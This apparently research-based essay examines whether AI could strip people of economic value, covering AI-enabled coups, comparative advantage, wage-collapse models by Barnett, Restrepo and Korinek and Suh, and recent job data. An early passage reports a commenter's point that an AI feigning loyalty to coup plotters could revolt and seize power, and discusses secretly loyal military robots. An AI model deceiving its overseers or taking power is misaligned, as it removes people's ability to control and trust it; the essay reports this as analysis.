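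A small group might also keep the best systems for itself. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough compute for about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, so if an AI system needed as much compute as a brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies. Even the low figure could give one person the help of a million expert hackers and planners.

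Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. They also want independent experts to search models for secret loyalties, and developers to adopt security measures that even their own executives cannot bypass. They say governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person can direct enough of it to seize power.

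Using several suppliers could make a coup more likely. Suppose there are three, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of delivering robots with a secret loyalty. If a plotter needs all three fleets, the chance of a successful plot falls from 10 per cent with one supplier to 0.1 per cent. But if any one fleet is enough, it rises to about 27 per cent. Using several suppliers therefore reduces the risk only if the loyal fleets can stop a disloyal one.

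A determined leader could also remove the safeguards before using the systems. Davidson and colleagues concede this, but reply that some safeguards take more than one person to remove, and that many leaders would consider a coup only if they saw an easy opportunity. That seems right for opportunists, but less so for a president who already controls the legislature and the courts. Sharing the most capable systems widely also increases the risk that someone will misuse or steal them.

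The largest uncertainty is technical, because the argument assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and the military route also needs robots that can do a soldier's work. Davidson and colleagues also don't estimate how many leaders would want to seize power this way. But their basic point does not require full automation. If a coup that once needed 10,000 willing soldiers needs only 500 people to maintain and direct the machines, the plotter has far fewer people to win over.

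The promise that Bessent described would not prevent such a coup. A rule that a human must be involved in every major military action does not stop a coup if that human is the one seizing power. The rule would help more if it required the involvement of several people who answered to different institutions.

### When the machines obey

AI systems in a machine revolt act against their owners' wishes, but in a preventive war or a coup they may be doing exactly what their owners ask. Better ways to make AI obedient would reduce the risk of a revolt, but could also give a general more dependable robots. Engineers looking for misalignment might find nothing wrong with a weapon that carried out an unlawful order perfectly, and an off-switch would not help if the general controlled it.

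One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it with a great deal and can't easily use other people to monitor it. If the AI was only pretending to be loyal, it could then revolt and take power for itself.

Robots that refuse unlawful orders would provide some protection, but they would need a way to decide which orders are unlawful. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the supreme court might give them opposite instructions, each claiming to have the law on its side. The robots would then have to disobey one of them, and whichever side they disobeyed might well call that a revolt.

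## Does comparative advantage guarantee people paid work?

Even if machines obey and nobody fights over them, employers might stop paying people enough to live on. People who expect this often compare workers to horses. Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) that people would lose their place as the most important factor in production, just as farm horses had lost theirs to tractors.

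Horses had survived earlier machines, and anyone who predicted before 1900 that machines would replace them would have been wrong. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and that competition from the railway had left only one by 1833. Yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because trains brought goods and passengers that horses then carried from the station.

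The petrol engine was different because it eventually replaced horses at nearly everything. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). The price of a grown horse, after inflation, more than halved between 1915 and 1925. Breeders quickly cut back, and by 1931 they produced only about half the foals needed to replace the animals that died. Slaughter mattered less at first, with slaughterhouses taking 6 per cent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, but that share reached 49 per cent by 1956, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959).

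Nobody breeds people for profit, so a fall in the value of human work would not shrink the population in this way. Instead, people would earn wages too low to live on.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015), in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, reply that people can own capital, vote and revolt, and that they often want other people to serve them. People can also learn new jobs, whereas horses "basically had one job", as the economist Brian Albrecht puts it in *You are not a horse*. But learning a new job helps only if machines can't do it too, and AGI by definition could. Property and votes can protect people's incomes without making their work more valuable. Economists who expect human work to keep its value usually rely on comparative advantage.

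### Why hire someone who is worse at the job?

The opportunity cost of using something is what it would have produced in its best alternative use. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if making it has a lower opportunity cost for them than for another producer, even if the other producer makes it faster. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) borrows a textbook example of an investor who types faster than his secretary. The investor still hires the secretary, because each hour he spent typing would take an hour away from making deals.

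Smith thinks AI could be in the investor's position. In his example, a certain amount of computing power can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000, while a human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medicine, so the AI should do the engineering and leave the patient to the human, even though it is five times better at medicine. If AI also made society enormously rich, patients might pay far more for a human doctor than they do now.

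The human doctor has a job in this example only because there isn't enough computing power to do both tasks. If computing power doubled and there were no more engineering worth doing, the AI would also see the patient. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had said well-paid work for everyone was possible, not certain. That outcome depends on some limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as a shortage of computing power.

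### A cook and a machine

Suppose an AI instance (one running copy of a system) can make 100 designs or 100 meals an hour, while a person can make 1 design or 10 meals. The instance gives up one design for each meal it makes, but the person gives up only a tenth of a design, so the person should cook.

If 50 meals are needed, the instance working alone would spend half an hour cooking and make 50 designs in the other half. If the person cooks 10 of the meals, the instance has time to make 60 designs. The person's hour of cooking therefore adds 10 designs to the total, although the person could have drawn only one in that hour.

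If AI makes both goods and its owners compete for customers, the price of a meal or a design will be a hundredth of the cost of renting an instance for an hour. The person makes 10 meals and so earns a tenth of the instance's rent. At a rent of $10, a meal costs 10 cents and the person earns $1 an hour. If the rent falls to 10 cents, the wage falls to 1 cent, but a meal now costs a tenth of a cent. An hour's wage still buys 10 meals. (Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds a similar link in a model of a whole economy, with wages approaching the opportunity cost of the computing power that could replace the work.)

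In the example so far, making a meal takes only work. But meals also need ingredients, which take land to grow, and AI cannot make more land. Suppose the ingredients for each meal cost 2 cents, however cheap AI becomes.

| Hourly rent of an AI instance | Person's hourly wage | Meals an hour's wage buys, if ingredients are free | Meals it buys, if ingredients cost 2 cents a meal |
|---|---|---|---|
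| $10 | $1 | 10 | 8.3 |
| $0.10 | $0.01 | 10 | 0.48 |
| $0.01 | $0.001 | 10 | 0.05 |

At the lowest rent, ten hours of cooking pays for half a meal, even though the person's comparative advantage in cooking is as large as it was at the start. Scarce energy would have the same effect as scarce land. The 2-cent figure may be too optimistic, since AI companies might bid for the same fields to build data centres or solar farms.

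Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that both sides can gain from trade, but it does not guarantee a living wage. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes a 2015 passage in which the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues called it "nonsensical" to suggest that machines could have a comparative advantage in everything. They are right, because comparative advantage is relative. If a machine gives up fewer chairs than a person does to make a table, it must give up more tables to make a chair. They also said that most workers would probably still have useful tasks to perform. That may be true, but a useful task may not pay enough to buy the worker's food.

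In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) argues that AGI won't make human work worthless. He notes that several of his critics agree, but they object that the work may be worth less than it costs to keep a person alive.

The same thing happened to horses. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, because in the time each takes to plough an acre, the horse could haul 5 ton-miles and the tractor 10. So each acre the horse ploughs frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if that extra haulage earns the farmer $1 a day and the horse costs $1.50 a day to keep, the farmer will get rid of the horse.

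Tractors also made horses cheaper to feed, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. That wasn't enough to keep horses in work, perhaps because a horse also needs a stable and much of the farmer's time. People might have a similar problem if AI made food very cheap but didn't lower the price of land for housing.

### How scarce will computing power be?

In the cooking example, the wage is always a tenth of the rent of an AI instance. If a person needs to earn $2 an hour to survive, the rent must be at least $20 an hour. The practical question is what would keep the rent that high.

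Smith answers that demand will grow, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more of everything, and AI's most valuable uses become more valuable. He concludes that no amount of computing power can make comparative advantage irrelevant. That is true, but a living wage requires the rent to stay above a particular level, and high demand also gives companies a reason to build more data centres. If companies can add as many instances as they like for 50 cents an hour each, competition will push the rent towards 50 cents and the cook's wage towards 5 cents, however rich everyone else is.

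One commenter on *What About The Horses?* argues that the number of AI systems isn't fixed, so an employer could buy a new system that does the job better than a person for less than the person's upkeep costs.

Smith replies to this kind of objection that chips are extremely hard to make. He cites Rock's Law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Since energy prices have not risen in the same way, he infers that something other than energy limits the supply of computing power. But newer factories make far more powerful chips, and the cost of a given calculation has fallen for decades even as factories have become more expensive. A shortage of chips could support wages for some years, but it is a weak reason to expect high wages indefinitely.

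Smith himself identifies the more serious danger, which is that people could end up competing with AI for energy, since both need it even though only AI needs computing power. If companies could always turn more energy into more computing power, he writes, it "could make economic sense to starve human beings" to run more AI. He thinks horses lost out in a similar way, because motor vehicles made more profitable use of the urban land that stables occupied and the time people spent caring for horses.

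### Could wages fall below subsistence?

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) makes the most explicit case that wages could fall that far. He assumes an AI that can replace human workers in every task, including physical tasks and any that people invent later. Under that assumption, each new AI system adds to the supply of labour as a new worker would.

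Barnett starts from a standard formula for an economy's output,

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is productivity, which rises with technology. The exponents are positive and add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. If labour grows and the rest stays the same, each extra worker adds less and the wage falls.

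Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, and AI raises the supply of labour a hundredfold while land stays fixed.

| What changes | Wage measured in goods | Wage measured in land |
|---|---|---|
| Labour × 100 | 16% of its old level | 1% |
| Labour and capital × 100 | 63% | 1% |
| Labour and capital × 100, productivity up 58% | 100% | 1% |

The first row resembles Barnett's worry that, over the next few decades, companies might add AI workers much faster than anyone can build the things those workers use. He notes that the world's computing power routinely doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a monumental task. But he admits that AI could also help build infrastructure and speed up research, and he thinks wages may well keep rising for many years after AGI arrives.

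Barnett expects land and energy to be the limits in the long run. Technology can make up for their scarcity only while it keeps improving, and it can't improve for ever. Growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, more AI workers would push wages down again, much as population growth did before the Industrial Revolution.

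In those days starvation set a floor under wages, because it shrank the workforce and made each remaining worker more valuable. With AGI, the cost of running an AI system would set the floor. Barnett thinks a system could do more work than a person on the same energy, if only because it would not get tired or lose concentration. Owners could therefore keep adding AI workers even after wages fell too low for people to live on.

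Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are personal guesses, not results of his formula. The 30,000-year calculation shows that progress must end eventually, but it is little help in judging whether that will happen by 2125.

His formula also implies that scarce land alone could take a very long time to push wages, measured in goods in general, down to subsistence. If the wage starts at 30 times subsistence and technology stands still, labour and capital would both have to grow about 600 trillion-fold with the exponents above. If the exponent for land were 0.3, growth of about 84,000-fold would be enough. But food and housing use more land than most goods do, so people could run short of them much sooner.

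Wages could also fall without any shortage of land, if investors stop buying equipment for people to use. In a simple model in the discussion of *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, investors choose between that equipment and machines that work alone. If the machines improve faster, investors move their money into them, and people have less equipment to work with. In one version, wages hold steady only if technology that helps people improves at least a third as fast as technology that replaces them. If the two improve by 1.5 and 10 per cent a year respectively, wages fall by about 2.5 per cent a year and halve in about 27 years.

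### More from the same land

Technology can help a fixed amount of land produce more for people, as the decline of farm horses also shows. A mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. Feed for horses and mules took up 93 million acres of American cropland in 1915, but only 5 million by 1960, according to Olmstead and Rhode. Farmers could use the freed land to grow food and fibre for people.

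Not all progress would help. In the last row of the table above, better technology restores the wage in goods but leaves the wage in land at 1 per cent of its old level, because it makes land more valuable too. Workers who have to rent land would need technology that produces more food or housing per acre, such as higher-yielding crops or taller buildings. AI might well provide that, but AI's owners could find more profitable uses for the land saved.

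### Who owns the land?

Some people also own land or capital, and they would gain as their property became more valuable. When labour and capital both grow a hundredfold in the example, output grows about 63-fold. Landowners receive a tenth of that, which is 6.3 times the economy's entire original output. If everyone owned an equal share of the land, each person would earn more than six times the old average income from it, measured in goods.

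But property is very unequally distributed. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that in every known society, the poorer half of the population has generally owned little more than 5 per cent of all wealth. If that half owned 5 per cent of the land in the example, the land would provide its members with an average of about 63 per cent of the old average income. That is far from starvation, but many people own nothing and would fall below this average.

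Barnett is still broadly optimistic about how well people will live, because they could also receive investment income, welfare payments and charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further and predict that full automation will probably make most people vastly better off even as wages collapse. They published the essay through Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work and so has an interest in that conclusion. Their position is still coherent, because low wages make people poor only if they have no other income.

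### What governments could reserve for people

In his 2026 repost, Smith recommends laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need. He also mentions taxing the owners of AI. A limit on data centres would keep AI scarce, so in the cooking example both the rent of an instance and the cook's wage would stay higher. A tax would let AI become as cheap as possible and give people part of the proceeds, which they could spend on food even if their wages were close to nothing.

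Under the limit, society gives up whatever the missing AI would have produced. The limit may also be hard for one country to maintain while its rivals keep building. A tax avoids the lost output, but people would then depend on the payments continuing.

Alaskans voted two to one to create a fund from oil revenue, and it has paid residents a yearly dividend for decades. Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest it as a model for sharing the income from robots. The 2014 dividend was $1,884, or about $5 a day, so a payment meant to replace wages would have to be many times larger.

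Smith thinks most governments would step in before people starved. That seems likely where voters have real power, but governments have sometimes let markets move essential resources away from poor people. Smith himself cites farms that take most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and cash-crop farming in India, which may have worsened a famine that killed millions in the late nineteenth century.

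### Work that only a person can do

Some jobs might escape competition from AI because customers want a person to do them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's examples are actors, coaches, therapists and the staff of a favourite bar. If diners will pay extra for a meal because a person cooked it, AI can't supply that meal at any price, and the cook's wage no longer depends on what an AI instance costs.

This may be the best reason to expect some well-paid human work even with very capable AI, but nobody knows how much of it there would be. A therapist needs clients with money to spend, and if other wages had collapsed, that money might have to come from property or government payments. Horses still have a niche of this kind. In 1999 the United States had about 5.3 million horses, almost all kept for recreation. That was about a fifth of the number of horses and mules on its farms in 1918.

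## What would people earn if computers could do all work?

In the cooking example, a person could earn no more than it cost to have a machine do the same job. In *We Won't be Missed*, written for a volume from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen if this were true of every job. He concludes that people would earn, on average, at least as much as in an economy without such machines, but that wages would shrink towards nothing as a share of national income. Restrepo discloses that he has belonged to Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

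### Work that growth needs

Restrepo assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that total compute will grow without limit. For physical work, he counts the energy that machines use as part of the compute. Some jobs can still require an enormous amount of compute, so it may make sense to leave those to people.

Restrepo applies the same assumption to work that seems to need a human touch. An AI therapist might need vast amounts of compute to make up for not being human, but he doubts that people would insist on a human therapist if they could have the equivalent of a team of world experts at any hour.

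He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without it. Either the amount of that work has to grow too, or the value of each extra unit rises without limit. His likely examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. The economy can keep growing without supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

Under these assumptions, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work. If one such task were left to people alone, the rest of the economy would outgrow it, and its price would rise until it was worth using compute to do it. Comparative advantage does not prevent this. When a very large country trades with a very small one, the large country may make both goods, because the small one cannot supply enough of either.

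People may keep some supplementary work. Restrepo raises the "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work will never be automated because compute has more valuable uses. Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune article, *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, overstates the paper's claim by presenting this possibility as Restrepo's main finding.

### From multiplying to adding

Suppose 100 workers do two kinds of work, design and construction, and output is the square root of the product of the two amounts, so neither produces anything without the other. Without computers, 50 people do each, and output is √(50 × 50) = 50 units, or half a unit per worker. Then computers arrive that can do as much work as 900 people, and later as much as 9,900.

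| What computers can do | Computer capacity, in workers | Output | Wage per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Design only | 900 | 300 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Design only | 9,900 | 995 | 5.0 | 50% |
| Design and construction | 900 | 500 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Design and construction | 9,900 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 1% |

As long as computers can only design, adding more of them makes construction workers more valuable, because the extra designs need someone to build them. Once computers can do both jobs, a worker is just one more unit of capacity. Output is then half of total capacity, and extra computers raise output without raising the wage.

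Restrepo proves that something similar happens in any economy that meets his assumptions. If all work is bottleneck work, output eventually becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the total compute, H is the compute it would take to replace everybody's work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Supplementary work that people keep for themselves adds another term, but its size is limited. People and computers add together because a person who does a job frees the compute that would otherwise have done it.

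No employer would pay a worker more than the cost of the compute that could do the same job, so the wage ceiling from the cooking example applies to every job, including supplementary work. A portrait painter may have no competition from computers, but only because painters charge less than the compute would cost.

Under the formula, the labour share is H/(Q + H). H stays roughly constant unless the population grows, while Q grows without limit, so the share tends to zero. Wages can still hold steady or rise as the labour share falls, if output per worker grows fast enough. According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), the US labour share fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. Output per worker had to rise by only 16 per cent over those 32 years to keep the average wage from falling.

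Wages could keep growing after full automation. Restrepo extends the model so that computers also do scientific research. If compute grows by 10 per cent a year and his measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find is 2, technology improves by 5 per cent a year and output grows by 15 per cent. Better technology makes a unit of compute, and the worker who replaces it, more productive, so his equations imply that wages would also grow by 5 per cent a year. The labour share would still tend to zero, because output would grow faster than wages.

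### Matching eight billion brains

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. He puts the world's computers at about 10²¹, but that figure dates from early 2023. By January 2026, the world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so these chips could perform about 1.5 × 10²².

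Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The table shows how long computers would take to match 8 billion people if that rate continued. The first row uses a much lower estimate of the computing needed to match people, based on language models instead of brains.

| Operations per second to replace one person | For 8 billion people | Growth needed from 10²¹ (2023) | Growth needed from 1.5 × 10²² (2026) |
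|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 8 × 10²² | 80-fold, 5 years | 5-fold, 2 years |
| 10¹⁶ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 80,000-fold, 12 years | 5,300-fold, 9 years |
| 10¹⁸ | 8 × 10²⁷ | 8 million-fold, 17 years | 530,000-fold, 14 years |

With Restrepo's brain figures, computers would match humanity between about 2035 and 2040 from either starting point. If they could also do all work by then, the labour share would be about 50 per cent. At the same rate of growth, it would fall to 1 per cent in less than five more years. (Lichtenberg gives 10¹⁸ as the capacity of all human brains combined, but that is Restrepo's upper figure for one brain. If it were the total, computers would have overtaken humanity long ago.)

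Such growth may not last. Epoch AI reports that the capacity companies add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grew by half each year instead of 2.6-fold, matching humanity would take 21 to 33 years from 2026. Electricity also limits growth. The chips of January 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts, so without gains in efficiency, 5,300 times as much compute would need about 53,000 gigawatts. That is roughly 15 times what the world's power stations now generate.

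In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that efficiency will keep improving fast enough. The performance a dollar buys in ordinary processors improved by 48 per cent a year in 1994–2004, but by only 8 per cent a year in 2008–13. Graphics chips, which most AI systems use, kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Better software can make up some of the shortfall, though Thompson and his co-authors expect that to reach limits too. They criticise Restrepo for assuming that compute will grow without asking who would pay for it. If costs fall slowly, companies might stop adding compute long before it could do everybody's work.

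The brain figures are also a poor guide to the cost of replacing a worker. That cost depends on how much compute a machine needs for the job, which may have little to do with how much computation the worker's brain does. Korinek and Suh (2024) point out in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that adding two numbers takes a computer one operation but probably takes a brain the equivalent of billions. Other tasks, such as recognising what is in front of you, feel effortless to people but need a lot of computation.

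This difference could make office work much cheaper to replace than physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) estimates that language models such as GPT-4 use 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations per second on reasoning tasks. The first row of the table uses the top of that range, although GPT-4 could not do most people's whole job. Physical tasks may need far more. If a plumbing repair took 10¹⁸ operations per second, it would use as much compute as 100,000 desk jobs at 10¹³. The paper shows that people could then keep some bottleneck work for a long time, or indefinitely if compute stopped growing, and wages would keep a share of income.

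Counting operations can also understate how fast AI capacity grows. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute grew 2.6-fold, because an agent's speed also depends on memory and on communication between chips. The dates in the table are therefore only rough illustrations.

### A zone without AGI

Restrepo also offers a proof that total wages would not fall. Suppose that after AGI arrives, 1 per cent of workers, with the same mix of skills as everyone else, move to a zone where nobody uses it. They work as people did before and produce 1 per cent of what the whole workforce used to produce. The rest of the economy loses their work, which in a competitive market is worth exactly what they earned. A competitive market already gets as much output as possible from its resources, so their move cannot raise total output. They therefore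 cannot produce more in the zone than they earned outside it. Since they earned 1 per cent of all wages, total wages must be at least as high as before AGI.

The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the people in the zone also need land, energy or metals, they have to compete with the AI economy for them. The economists Benzell and Fradkin discuss this problem in their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Benzell says the proof relies on there always being a forest where anyone can take wood and make a knife, and a powerful AI might need that wood first.

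Restrepo acknowledges the problem but replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, the sum of wages and income from scarce resources would still rise. People own those resources "just as we own labor", he writes. Humanity as a whole does own them, but that does not help a worker who owns no land.

He also assumes constant returns to scale, which means a small group can produce as much per person as a large one. But a zone of 10,000 people could not make its own antibiotics or jet engines. Thompson and his colleagues have other objections to this assumption, including that scarce minerals may limit growth whatever AI can do.

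The proof's most important limit is that it starts from an economy in which computers do no work. In the design and construction example, the wage is 0.5 without computers, rises to 1.5 when computers can design, and returns to 0.5 when they can also build. Wages end up no lower than they began, as Restrepo says, but people who had been earning 1.5 would see their pay fall by two-thirds. Today's workers are in a similar position, because computers already do some of the work and make the rest more valuable. Thompson and colleagues say it is unclear whether workers would gain from going from today's partial automation to full automation. They cite research showing that wages have fallen when machines took over the parts of workers' jobs that needed the most expertise.

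Benzell saw a 70 per cent chance that average real wages would be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and raised his estimate to 71 per cent after discussing the paper.

### Gradual change or sudden drops

The path of wages depends on whether compute or software limits automation. If the software exists but compute is scarce, companies first automate the tasks that need the least compute. Workers gradually move to other tasks, and they are still doing the ones that need the most compute when computers become cheap enough to compete. Restrepo finds that total wages rise continuously in this case. Some groups still have periods of falling pay, but no sudden drops.

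If compute is plentiful but the software is missing, companies automate each task as soon as someone works out how. Wages may jump up or down when that happens. When computers learn the last task that a group of workers could still do better or more cheaply, those workers' pay always drops, because they have no such task left to move to. A court interpreter might earn more every year while only people can handle hearings, then lose most of that pay within months of a computer learning to handle them.

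The fall from 1.5 to 0.5 in the example is this kind of drop. If software for both design and construction had existed from the start, and companies had added computers gradually, the wage would have stayed at 0.5, with no boom or crash.

Lichtenberg thinks the present looks more like the jagged path, with AI abilities advancing in sudden leaps. But Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Restrepo expects the real path could combine both, and Thompson and his colleagues agree that automating some tasks will require better software, while automating others will require cheaper compute.

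People may also keep their jobs long after computers can do most of the tasks involved. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) assumes that a person keeps a job until computers can do all of its core tasks. If every job has ten core tasks, spread at random, people still hold 89 per cent of jobs when computers can do 80 per cent of tasks. They hold 40 per cent of jobs when computers can do 95 per cent of tasks, and under 10 per cent when computers can do 99 per cent. Employment could therefore look healthy for years and then fall rapidly. Real tasks are not spread at random, though, and an employer might cut staff long before automating an entire job.

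### When wages collapse

Korinek and Suh model how fast computers take over tasks and how fast the economy builds up capital, such as machines and buildings. Automation can reduce wages because workers crowd into the shrinking number of tasks that only people can do. More capital raises wages, as long as people are still needed to work alongside it.

In one of their examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour. By the time machines can do 83 per cent of tasks, the wage has risen to almost seven times its level without automation. It then falls by about 85 per cent before machines can do 91 per cent. At that point there are more people than are needed for the tasks machines can't do, so some have to do the same work as machines for the same return.

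Korinek and Suh then simulate four futures:

| Scenario | What computers can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, but never all of them | They rise by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
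| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some stay out of reach | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

These collapses are consistent with Restrepo's proof. With Korinek and Suh's figures, the wage falls by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.4 to 0.5. In their model, 0.5 is also what people would earn if machines could do nothing. In both papers, wages can therefore fall far below today's level without falling below what people could earn with no automation at all.

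Wages can collapse even if computers never learn every task, as *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) stresses. With the same figures, wages grow fastest in the long run if computers take over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. At 15 per cent, wages still grow, but only a third as fast. Above 18 per cent, automation outpaces the supply of new capital and wages collapse. The exact thresholds mean little, since they come from a model in which an economy with AGI grows by 18 per cent a year. But the speed of automation plausibly matters as much as how many tasks are eventually automated.

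Korinek and Suh therefore consider slowing automation down. In their baseline scenario, a government that wanted the highest wage growth would start to hold automation back after year 14, and wages would keep rising instead of collapsing. Society would lose little output at first, but would eventually give up almost all of the output it could have had.

Faster technological progress could raise wages again after a collapse, and in one version of the model, automated research makes them grow explosively. Korinek and Suh caution that scarce resources would probably limit this growth eventually. When they add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario.

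### Paying for a person

Restrepo's ceiling on wages does not apply to work that compute cannot replace at any price. Thompson and his colleagues give sport as an example, since people watch athletes partly to see humans struggle. A robot that ran 100 metres in four seconds would not put sprinters out of work. Benzell's example is a Jewish ceremony in which a father pays a man of priestly descent five silver coins to redeem his firstborn son. Fradkin can imagine a virtual priest collecting the money, but Benzell replies that human rabbis would decide whether that counted.

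Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people, such as priest, judge and lawmaker, "nostalgic". They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after computers could do everything. However, some of the jobs might not last. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, it would become hard to justify letting human judges send anyone to prison. A robot might also pass for a human priest, perhaps by deliberately making a few mistakes.

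A small but steady share of spending would be enough to support high wages. Suppose output grows a hundredfold and people spend 5 per cent of their income on services they want from a human being. Total wages would then be five times the economy's original output. If wages made up 60 per cent of income at the start, they would have risen more than eightfold. But if people spent only as much on these services as they do now, wages would stay the same and labour's share of income would fall to 0.6 per cent.

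So it matters whether people want more human service as they get richer. Thompson and his colleagues note that rising incomes have shifted demand towards healthcare, education and entertainment. This is encouraging, but it does not show that customers wanted the human part, because until recently machines could not provide most of these services. Fradkin suspects that demand for live concerts is limited. Pay for human services might also be very unequal, since millions of people can watch the same athlete.

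Economic growth would not depend on demand for human work. Thompson and his colleagues show that the economy could keep growing even if only people did sport and similar activities, as long as computers could do enough of the other work. Benzell sees an over 90 per cent chance that workers' share of income would fall by a very large amount, but an under 10 per cent chance that it would drop below about 1 per cent within a century of AGI.

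### Who would buy the output?

Companies could replace all their workers and still find buyers, because whatever a company earns from its sales becomes somebody's income. This answers the common objection that nobody would have the money to buy what the machines made. In the earlier example, when computers with the capacity of 900 workers do both design and construction, the workers receive 50 of the 500 units and the owners of the computers receive 450, so the owners can buy the output that the workers cannot afford.

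Owners of capital might buy very different things from wage earners. A factory that made cheap shoes for wage earners could close while one that made parts for power stations expanded. With the figures Korinek and Suh use, the economy in their model eventually invests 56 per cent of its output in more capital after full automation and consumes the other 44 per cent.

The loss of customers would give any single company little reason to keep its workers. Suppose a company makes one-thousandth of all consumer sales and saves $1 million in wages by automating. Even if its former workers had spent all that money, the company would lose only about $1,000 in sales. Other companies would lose the rest, and they would face the same choice.

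The objection is stronger as a warning about the transition. If wages fell faster than owners increased their spending or found projects worth investing in, goods would go unsold and the economy could fall into a severe slump. Korinek and Suh's model cannot produce such a slump, because a single household in it does all the work, owns all the capital and invests everything it does not consume. Benzell and Fradkin point out that Restrepo says little about consumers. A government could restore demand by giving people money to spend, but it could also do so by paying for more data centres or weapons, which would not help people who had lost their wages.

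## What does the job market show so far?

In the models above, jobs and wages can look healthy for years before they collapse. A single month of employment data, good or bad, is poor evidence about whether people will keep their economic value. Longer trends would be better evidence, though each can have other causes.

| What to watch | What economic uselessness would look like | What else could cause it |
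|---|---|---|
| Total employment | It falls for years while output grows | Retirement, less immigration |
| Employment in jobs that AI can do | It falls at every age | Remote work, a general slump in hiring |
| Pay for work that machines can do entirely | It falls towards the cost of the computing power | Competition from cheaper workers abroad |
| Labour share of income | It falls much faster than before | Higher profits at a few large firms |
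| New occupations | They employ too few people to make up for the losses | Statistics that record new work late |

The prediction would look doubtful if pay held up for many years in jobs that machines could do entirely and more cheaply, or if people who lost their jobs kept finding work in new occupations.

### Few new jobs, low unemployment

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Yet unemployment fell to 4 per cent, from 4.5 per cent a year earlier. Unemployment can fall while employers cut jobs because the labour force, meaning people who have a job or are looking for one, is shrinking. With more retirements and fewer immigrants, the economy needs only zero to 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up with the working-age population, down from more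 than 150,000 in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). Employers added an average of 70,000 a month in the first eleven months of 2026.

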